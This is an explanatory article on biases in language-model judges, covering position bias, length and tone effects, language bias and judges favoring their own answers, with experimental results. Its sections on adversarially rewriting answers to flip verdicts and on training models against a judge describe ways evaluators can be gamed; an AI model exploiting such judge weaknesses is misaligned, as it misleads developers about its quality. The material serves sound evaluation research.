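These effects make a single score less trustworthy, but they threaten a ranking less. Every answer is scored with the same rubric in the same order, so the shift affects all the answers to some extent, as leniency does. In a pairwise comparison, however, only one answer can appear first, so position bias can change which answer ranks higher.

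A judge that keeps choosing the first answer may have a position bias or a preference for the label "A," because pairwise prompts usually give that label to the first answer. An evaluator can tell which by swapping the labels while keeping the answers in the same order. If the judge then chooses the second answer, now labeled "A," it is responding to the label. Ordinary order swapping gives each answer both positions and both labels, so it balances the two effects without separating them.

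### What the two orders reveal

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.3, and first place adds 0.5 to whichever answer has it.

| Order | True difference (A − B) | Effect of first place | Judge's preference for A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | A |
| B first | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | B |

If answer A is better than answer B by 0.3, and position bias adds 0.5 in favor of whichever answer comes first, the judge picks the first answer in both orders. The two verdicts contradict each other, so the evaluator records a tie. If the judge also reports how strongly it prefers A, the evaluator can average the two values, 0.8 and −0.2, and recover the true difference of 0.3. With verdicts alone, swapping the order prevents the bias from deciding the winner but hides any difference in quality smaller than the bias.

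A real judge's verdicts also vary by chance. If both impressions fluctuate as in the simplest version of Thurstone's law, this judge picks A 71% of the time when A comes first and 44% when B does. The average is 58%, almost exactly what it would be without the bias. If the bias is equally strong in both orders, the average is above 50% only when A is better. Win rates over many questions can therefore stay accurate even if many pairs end in a tie.

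Position bias is hard to measure by counting contradictions, as the same numbers show. If the two runs vary independently, this judge contradicts itself on 52% of pairs, but an unbiased judge with the same amount of random variation would do so on 49%. The direction of the contradictions is more informative. The biased judge picks the answer shown first both times on 40% of pairs and the answer shown second both times on 13%, while the unbiased judge would do each on 24%.

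### How large the bias is

Zheng and colleagues described position bias in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that established language model judges as an alternative to collecting human preferences. A systematic study by Shi and colleagues in 2024 found that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two measures from this early work. Position consistency is how stable a verdict is when the answers swap places, and preference fairness is how far the judge favors one place over the other.

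The bias is much smaller in the newest models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers to 439 questions and also sent each original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on a plain repeat from the share that changed after the swap. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

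Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found more disagreement between the two orders. Their judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous models' answers. The judges could declare a tie. Each judge went through the whole procedure three times on about 500 of the pairs.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Tie after combining the orders | Same result all three times |
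|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 11.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 13.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 14.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 17.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 22.1% | 80.7% |

The last column helps explain the difference from Lukassen and colleagues' results. Sonnet 5.5 often changed its result on identical prompts, so many of its contradictions are probably due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never did, so the order of the answers must account for nearly all of the 14.2% of pairs on which its verdicts differed. Position bias still seems to be a problem for some of the cheaper judges in use in 2026.

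Position bias also affects typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models and found position bias in all of them. The bias changed up to 24 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

The direction of the bias varies too. On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second on 4.2%. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored whichever summary came second. Of the 908 pairs where swapping the order changed its choice, it picked the second summary both times on 794 and the first both times on only one.

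The same judge can favor the first text in one task and the second in another. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had GPT-5.4 mini compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When reversing the order of a pair changed the verdict, the judge had picked the first text 97% of the time in the readability task and 3% of the time in the essay task. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and apply the same correction to every task.

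### Close answers and distant ones

Position affects verdicts most when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an easy and a hard set of comparisons from the same 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers for the easy set, while a single model wrote all six answers to each question for the hard set. When the two answers in a pair were swapped, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%. These figures include chance variation as well as position bias.

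Brocai and Becker had a human ranking of the texts, so they could also check how much the inconsistency mattered. In their readability task, teachers had compared excerpts from school texts, and the judges compared 200 of the same excerpts in both orders. The table shows how often each judge kept its choice when the order changed, and how closely its final ranking matched the teachers' (1 is a perfect match).

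| Judge | Kept its choice, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Match with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma 3 4B's ranking was about as good as GPT-5.4 nano's, though Gemma looks useless by the usual measure, which is how often a judge changes its choice when the two texts are swapped. Gemma changed its choice on 78% of pairs, always in favor of the first text, while GPT-5.4 nano changed its choice on only 22%.

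Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley-Terry model. If two texts differ by 0.1 on its scale, the better one wins 52% of the time, so a wrong verdict is nearly as likely as a right one and barely affects the ratings. If they differ by 3, the better one wins 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict is strong evidence against the true order. Across their six judges and two tasks, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

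This is a good argument against rejecting a judge for often changing its verdict on texts of nearly equal quality, but a weaker one for ignoring position bias. The judges were small models, and the texts came from schools, where quality varies widely. Leaderboards, by contrast, compare top models of similar quality, and best-of-N selection compares several answers by the same model. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

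The pattern also fits the earlier warning that matching answers on length and tone can make position bias worse, since it leaves the judge fewer other differences to judge by.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Effect on position bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order and combine the verdicts | Most pairs that the bias would have decided become ties | Twice as many calls to the judge, and small real differences are lost |
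| Swap the order and average the probabilities | The bias cancels, and small differences can survive | Twice as many calls, and the judge has to report probabilities or graded scores |
| Allow ties | The judge doesn't have to pick a winner when it sees no difference | The judge may call a tie when one answer is better |
| Randomize the order | The bias evens out over many comparisons | No extra calls, but any single verdict may still be biased |

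A tie produced by order swapping may be weak evidence that the answers are equally good. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) collected four votes on each pair of answers from Qwen3.6-27B, two in each order, with the model set to answer as predictably as possible. In 905 of the 929 pairs that tied two to two, the model had voted for whichever answer came first all four times.

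The damage from such ties depends on how the evaluator treats them. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time in either order. With four votes, two in each order, the better answer gets at least three votes 48% of the time, and 35% of pairs are tied. Now suppose position bias makes the judge pick the better answer 100% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. The average is still 60%, but the better answer wins only 36% of the time, and 64% of pairs are tied. If ties count as failures, the bias lowers accuracy from 48% to 36%. If the evaluator breaks ties with a coin flip, the bias raises accuracy from 65% to 68%, because the biased judge's errors lead to ties but never to a majority for the worse answer.

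Breaking ties at random makes sense in best-of-N selection, where the user needs some answer. In training, it may be better to leave tied pairs out, because a coin flip would reward one answer for no reason.

Averaging the probabilities from both orders avoids many of these ties. When Lukassen and colleagues did this with typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. The gain may be small because position mostly decides pairs that were already close. Doubling the calls is affordable with decision models, since a typical 2026 language model judge costs 37 times as much per verdict.

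Wang and colleagues found that extreme differences between the two orders were less common when judges gave a score directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first.

Trying every order is impractical in listwise ranking, because five answers can appear in 120 orders. Evaluators can instead randomize the order in each prompt, or use five prompts that rotate each answer through every place. The bias may be small enough for either method to work well. In one evaluation of five models, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that an answer's chance of being ranked best ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. Wang and colleagues found that position affected listwise judges most when they had to produce the ranking directly, and least when they completed an intermediate step first.

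Developers can also train judges to be consistent, by rewarding them both for reaching the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders. Rewarding consistency alone would be a mistake, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Similarly, the most reliable of the Air Force rating forms were the least valid. In Han and Kim's data, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge across orders, but its ranking of the models matched the human votes less closely than Claude Haiku 4.5's. That doesn't prove Opus was wrong, because the votes reflect users' preferences and not necessarily which answer is correct.

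### Forced verdicts and equal answers

Personality tests ban ties because an applicant could otherwise answer "both equally" to every pair and never reveal which statement fits better. That reason doesn't apply to a language model judge, which has no such motive to avoid choosing and may be right to call two responses equally good.

If two answers are equally good and the judge has to choose one, any remaining bias determines the choice. Brocai and Becker asked their judges to pick the better of two student essays, without offering a tie. In 28% of the pairs, human graders had given both essays the same grade. GPT-5.4 mini kept its choice after the essays' order was swapped on 62% of these pairs, compared with 84% of the pairs at least two grades apart. Leaving out the pairs with equal grades made every judge's ranking slightly more accurate, which suggests that the forced verdicts on them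 had mostly added noise.

A ban on ties does the most harm when the judge sees each pair only once. With order swapping, a judge that picks the first of two equal answers both times produces a tie anyway, so offering a tie as an option may add little. In Han and Kim's results, the judges declared a tie in both orders on at most 1% of pairs, and nearly all of the final ties came from verdicts that differed between the orders. However, the sample left out pairs that users had called a tie, so it probably contained few pairs of equal answers.

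Encouraging ties has its own risks. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers that both reached the right conclusion, but one left out or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. As the instructions to ignore citations and other aspects of presentation became stricter, the judges began to call some of these pairs ties. They were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was wrong, so a test made up only of such pairs would have missed the problem.

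The best setup for a judge probably allows ties without encouraging them, swaps the order of the answers, and uses graded preferences where they are available. This setup doesn't require the strict choice that defines forced-choice questions for people.

Order effects in people would also do less damage to a personality test than a judge's order effects do to a comparison of two models. If every applicant gets the same form, and listing "Get chores done right away" first raises its appeal by 0.2 for all of them, Thurstonian scoring would treat the increase as part of the statement's average appeal. The applicants' ranking would stay about the same unless some were more sensitive to order than others. In a pairwise comparison of two models, the same 0.2 would favor the model whose answer is listed first.

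It is harder to say whether people are less prone to position bias than language models. Feng, Wang and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students, whose verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent on both. But the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so the human figures include ordinary disagreements between people as well as any position bias.

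## Irrelevant features that weigh more in side-by-side judging

Order swapping can't remove a bias toward features of the answers themselves, such as the length and confidence of answer B in the bread example. Most experiments on judges suggest that side-by-side comparison strengthens such biases, whereas comparison in a good personality test weakens them.

### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested three distractor features: an assertive tone, wordy and complicated language, and a flattering, very polite tone. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older models, and proceeded in three steps:

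1. The judge evaluates two answers, either by comparing them or by scoring each from 1 to 7.
2. Another model, o3-mini, rewrites the losing answer to add one of the features. Its instructions are to leave all facts and numbers alone, including wrong ones.
3. The judge evaluates the pair again. If the rewritten answer now wins, the researchers count a flip.

In one assertive rewrite, a plain statement about bus passengers became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the rewrites flipped about 35% of side-by-side comparisons and 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. The larger judges were not clearly more resistant.

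The two flip rates are not fully comparable, because scores can tie. If a rewrite raises the losing answer from 5 to 6 and the other answer also has a 6, the better answer has lost its lead, but this doesn't count as a flip. Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs that were equally good by design. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while side-by-side comparisons tied on only 2% to 7%. Scores therefore probably appear robust partly because they are too coarse to register small differences.

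The experiment also lacks a control in which o3-mini rewrites the answer without adding a distractor. Each of the three features flipped between 34.9% and 35.5% of comparisons. These similar rates would make sense if much of the effect came from having a newer model rewrite an older model's answer.

### Pairs with a known better answer

In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. One answer followed all three, and the other broke one, two or three of them. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, the two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing the answers, especially if the faulty one broke only one or two instructions. Their accuracy hardly changed when they scored each answer separately. Coarse scores can't explain this result, because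 a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking here.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. In one pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists uses in transport, medicine and finance. The table shows how often four judges agreed with the human labels on these pairs and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. PRePair is the paper's proposed remedy.

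| Judge | LLMBar: scores | LLMBar: comparison | LLMBar: PRePair | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: comparison | MT-Bench: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

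On the misleading pairs, every judge did better when scoring answers separately, although the gap was only 1.9 points for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when comparing answers, so it must have tended to pick the misleading ones.

On MT-Bench, comparison did better than scoring for all four. Ties probably put scoring at a disadvantage there, but they don't fully explain the gap. Jeong and colleagues also tested 358 ordinary pairs with finer scores, calculated as the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probability, and comparison still did better by 4 to 12 points.

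Jeong and colleagues blame errors in side-by-side judging on superficial features such as length and an authoritative tone. The misleading answers in LLMBar combine several such features, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

### Separate reasoning before the comparison

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer and then chosen it anyway. PRePair tries to prevent this by postponing the comparison:

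1. The judge sees the question and answer A alone, and writes a short critique that looks for serious faults. It gives no score.
2. In a separate prompt, the judge does the same for answer B.
3. The judge receives both critiques and picks the better answer.

Across six judges, PRePair beat ordinary comparison on LLMBar by an average of 11 percentage points. Most of the gain came from weaker judges, and GPT-4o improved by only 0.3 points. Critiquing the answers separately seems to matter more than the extra reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 54.2% when it wrote the critiques separately and 37.6% when it wrote both with the two answers in view.

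On MT-Bench, PRePair kept most of the advantage of comparison, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini each scored about three points lower with it. It also needs an extra judge call for each answer, although an evaluator can reuse a critique when comparing the same answer with several others.

### Why the feature doesn't cancel

A comparison cancels a bias only if the bias affects both options equally. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.4, but a judge scoring the answers separately adds 0.3 to B's score for its length and confidence. The table shows what could happen when the judge compares them side by side.

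| Situation | A − B | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 | A |
| Comparison doubles every difference | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 | A |
| Comparison raises only the pull of length and confidence, to 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | B |
| Both answers are equally long and confident | 0.4 − 0 = +0.4 | A |

GPT-4o mini's drop from 78% to 68% on LLMBar suggests that comparing the answers gave superficial features more weight relative to substance. Greater sensitivity to every difference would not explain the drop, because it would break ties without changing winners, and the LLMBar scores were probability-weighted averages, which rarely tie.

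Jeong and colleagues suggest that judges act like interviewers who choose the more fluent speaker over the candidate with better technical skills. They cite research showing that people facing complex choices often simplify them by considering only some of the information. Their experiments don't show whether the same thing happens inside a language model.

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied newer judges that evaluate recorded speech, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Making a recording 6 decibels louder doesn't change the speech, but all five judges that made comparisons favored the louder version. They preferred it 58% of the time on average, counting a tie as half. One of them, SQ-LLM, had given the two versions identical scores.

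Wording had a larger effect. When two recordings expressed the same meaning, the judges preferred the more fully worded one 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners. Padding the shorter recording with silence to match the longer one's length barely changed this preference, so the judges weren't simply rewarding duration. When they scored each recording separately, they showed no consistent preference for fuller wording.

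An irrelevant difference can therefore decide a comparison without showing up in the scores. As with the text judges, some of the scores may have been too coarse to register an existing preference. The human listeners also favored the louder recordings, 61% of the time, so this weakness isn't unique to models.

### Answers in different languages

An answer's language can also sway a judge. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The prompt included an instruction to ignore language. The bias measure was a judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60%, for example, would lean toward English by 20 points.

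Most judges leaned toward English when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favored the other language.

One possible cause is that judges prefer text they find predictable. Predictability explained some of the bias, but answers in low-resource languages such as Yoruba did worse than their predictability would imply.

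The study didn't have judges score answers separately, so it can't show whether comparison makes language bias worse. Earlier studies found that judges also favor widely used languages when they score each answer separately. Translating both answers into one language would remove the language difference between them, but it wouldn't make the judge competent in that language. Two of the judges performed close to chance in Yoruba and Swahili.

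### Matching answers on length and style

An evaluator can compare each answer with a rival of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tried this on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The researchers asked GPT-4 for answers in three styles, then compared the win rates based on the judge's choices with those based on people's choices.

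| Style of answer | Usual baseline: people | Usual baseline: judge | Similar length: people | Similar length: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Written for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The judge's win rates were 3 to 5 points above people's with the usual baseline, but within about one point of them with rivals of similar length. People's preferences changed too, and concise answers won almost three times as often against rivals of similar length. Premise 4, that matching cancels a judge's biases, therefore has some support for length, but only if the evaluator does the matching.

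A cheaper option is to correct for length afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdicts from the quality of the model's answers and the difference in length. In simplified form:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(quality + b × length difference)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and b is the effect of length on the judge. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. The corrected win rates follow human rankings more closely and are harder to game. An evaluator could add other features to the formula, such as the use of lists.

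*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* reports that this correction's estimates differed from human win rates by 7 to 24 points. But the correction estimates the result for answers of equal length, and the people had judged answers of unequal length. Compared with human win rates for answers of similar length, the errors are about 6, 2 and 10 points. Matching the answers by length directly is still more accurate.

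The correction also needs both short and long answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the correction may fail for a model whose answers are nearly always long.

Cutting every answer to the same length would create another problem, because a longer answer can be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on padded answers and on truncated ones. Three judges favored padding, a Claude model preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. An evaluator would want to remove the preference for padding but keep the preference for complete answers.

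Length may also affect current judges' verdicts less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length. They used the answers as written, though, so length could vary with quality. Rewriting answers to change only their length would separate the two effects.

There is less evidence for controlling style. An evaluator could have a third model rewrite both answers in the same plain style, but the rewriting might add or remove mistakes. For speech, Huo and colleagues recommend equalizing the volume and trimming silence before judging, which is easier because neither changes the words.

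### Agreement with people

Many researchers favor comparison because they believe it agrees better with human judgments, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) repeats this view. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) gives it modest support. In its tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ordered items as people did up to 4 percentage points more often when comparing than when scoring, although one measure showed no gain.

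*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between scoring replies individually and comparing them side by side. Many judges gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs tied. Qwen 2.5 72B varied its scores, and on coherence those scores agreed with people's judgments better than its comparisons did.

Different judges also agree more when they compare answers than when they score them. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated how reliably a single judge could rank models if it had unlimited questions, where 1 means that the choice of judge makes no difference. The estimate was 0.99 for comparison. For scoring from 0 to 5 with six current judges, it was 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the questions. But judges can agree because they share a bias, as human raters of managers sometimes do.

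A judge can agree with people fairly often without assessing the substance of an answer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that a predictor using only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench.

This helps explain why one format does better on MT-Bench and the other on LLMBar. In ordinary answers, detail and polish often accompany quality, or at least appeal to human labelers, so a judge that favors them will agree with people more often. In LLMBar, the more polished answer is the wrong one, so the same preference leads to errors.

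An evaluator needs to know whether anyone has optimized the answers to please a judge. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, and the models' Elo ratings rose considerably when the judge compared answers side by side, but less when it scored each answer separately. Training a model against a judge that compares answers could push its answers in the same direction, even if no one intends it. Separate scoring or PRePair looks safer in these cases, especially for checking correctness or compliance with instructions.

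Comparing ordinary answers of similar length can reveal differences that don't show up in tied scores, but those differences may be trivial. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small GPT models repeatedly judged pairs of strong answers. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges usually picked a winner. When the judges repeated a comparison, about 14% of verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict.

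## Self-preference when the judge compares its own answer with another

Comparing two answers doesn't cancel self-preference, because the bias always favors the judge's own answer, whereas a distractor feature such as length can belong to either one.

A judge that usually picks its own answers may still be fair, because its answers may be better. If they are, replacing the judge could make the verdicts worse. A judge may also favor its whole model family, meaning the related models from one developer. In that case, replacing it with another model from that family would be no improvement.

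Two papers from 2024 started much of the work on this bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge news summaries. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found significant self-preference in GPT-4. They also found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so it could favor that writing without recognizing it.

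### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

Researchers can tell a justified preference from a biased one when a program can check the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the analysis focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

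Stronger models picked their own answers more often, and they were usually justified in doing so. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a math problem, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. These figures are compatible because Qwen2.5-72B seldom got a problem wrong that the other model got right.

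Most work for judges has no answer key, so researchers need other ways to hold quality constant. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments," which stand in for the answers' true quality. Three other controls recur in the research:

| Control | What stays fixed | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
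| Outside judges | The answer | Its rank from its author and from other judges | The other judges may share a taste or a mistake |
| Equal-quality pairs | The quality of the two answers, as estimated by other models | How often the judge picks its own answer, and how often it picks a given answer when it wrote neither | Equal scores can hide real differences |
| Checkable answers | Which answer is correct | How often the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one | The judge may be just as wrong about other models' answers |

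These researchers pair answers that are equally good, so that the judge's choice depends on influences other than quality. Such pairs are useful for measuring self-preference, but they don't remove it. The designer of a personality test does the reverse, pairing statements that are equally tempting so that the choice depends on which one is true.

### Uncertainty that looks like self-preference

Suppose a judge can't solve a math problem and guesses at random between its own wrong answer and another model's correct one. It will pick its own answer half the time. A researcher who counts those choices as bias will report 50% harmful self-preference, even though authorship didn't affect the judge's choices.

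Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this with a substitution. They take a case in which the judge's own answer was worse than the rival's, replace it with another model's answer that was also worse, and ask the judge again:

self-preference = (chance of picking its own worse answer) − (chance of picking another model's worse answer)

They applied this baseline to four earlier experiments totaling 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time. It picked other models' wrong answers almost as often, which left a bias of 0.3 percentage points.

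Results varied widely around the average. Half of the experiments no longer showed statistically significant self-preference. In some, the preference reversed. In a repeat of the news summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. Reversals count as reductions of more than 100%, which raises the average. Some of the larger models kept a substantial bias. It was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B on math problems.

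Roytburg and colleagues also limited the substitutes to answers with the same mistake as the judge's own, because an obviously wrong answer would be a poor substitute for a subtly wrong one. The results were similar. This suggests that a judge often picks its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering, and that it would also pick someone else's answer with that mistake.

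The baseline also weakens the evidence that written reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. With the baseline substitution, this benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to become more biased. Pombal and colleagues also saw no benefit from raising the reasoning effort of two newer judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate overall, but its ratio of wrong passes for its own answers to wrong passes for unrelated models' answers rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

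### Eight judges and 620 clinical questions

The judges in that reanalysis were mostly models from 2024 or earlier. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical AI platform. Each then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without being told which model had written which. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the answers from best to worst with no ties.

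The main measure compares the ranks that one answer received:

rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote it)

First place is rank 1, so a positive result means that the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average difference was 1.22 positions. The average ranks in the table below follow from the reported biases and from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

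| Judge | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Rank bias | Its score for its own answers, minus the other judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 1.74 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.66 | 1.44 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.62 | 5.89 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
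| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 4.02 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.46 | 3.81 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.00 | 6.68 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Uncertainty can't explain most of this bias. A judge that ranked the answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, ranking good answers too low and bad ones too high. These errors would cancel out across the eight judges. Uncertainty could still explain the small biases of the two Qwen judges, because the other judges placed the Qwen models' answers near the bottom, where random errors mostly move an answer up.

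The size of the bias also depends on how far an answer can rise in the ranking. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could promote them by only about one position, and it promoted them by nearly that much (0.97). This figure therefore doesn't show that Opus is fairer than the GPT judges.

The average of 1.22 slightly overstates how far judges promote their own answers. The ranks in a list have a fixed total, so a judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down. If every judge moves its own answer up by b positions, it moves each of the other seven down by b ÷ 7 on average. The measured bias is then b + b ÷ 7, so a result of 1.22 means that b is about 1.07.

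Changing the instructions made little difference. On a sample of 100 questions, judges that ranked the answers without the five criteria had an average bias of 1.26. On another 200 questions, Ansari and colleagues labeled every answer with its author's name, and the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. In a second experiment, the models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations and ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 positions too high, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

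The judges generally ranked longer answers higher, and doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 positions. A preference for length that all the judges share doesn't affect the rank bias, because the author and the other judges rank the same answer, but a preference that only the author has can still affect it. Physicians have not yet checked the rankings, so in some cases the author may have been right and the other seven judges wrong.

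### How a harsh judge can favor itself

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A harsh judge that favors its own answers can produce this combination. Suppose a judge takes two points off every answer and adds 1.5 to its own. If its own answer has a true value of 6 and the other has a true value of 7, it scores its own 5.5 and the other 5.

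| | Own answer | Rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 7 |
| Severity | −2 | −2 |
| Bonus for its own answer | +1.5 | 0 |
| Judge's value | 5.5 | 5 |

An accurate outside judge would score the first answer 6, so the author seems half a point too hard on itself. But the author also ranks its answer first when it should be second. Its severity lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The bonus it gives its own answer does, because it raises only one score. Ranking therefore makes self-preference easier to see but does not reduce it.

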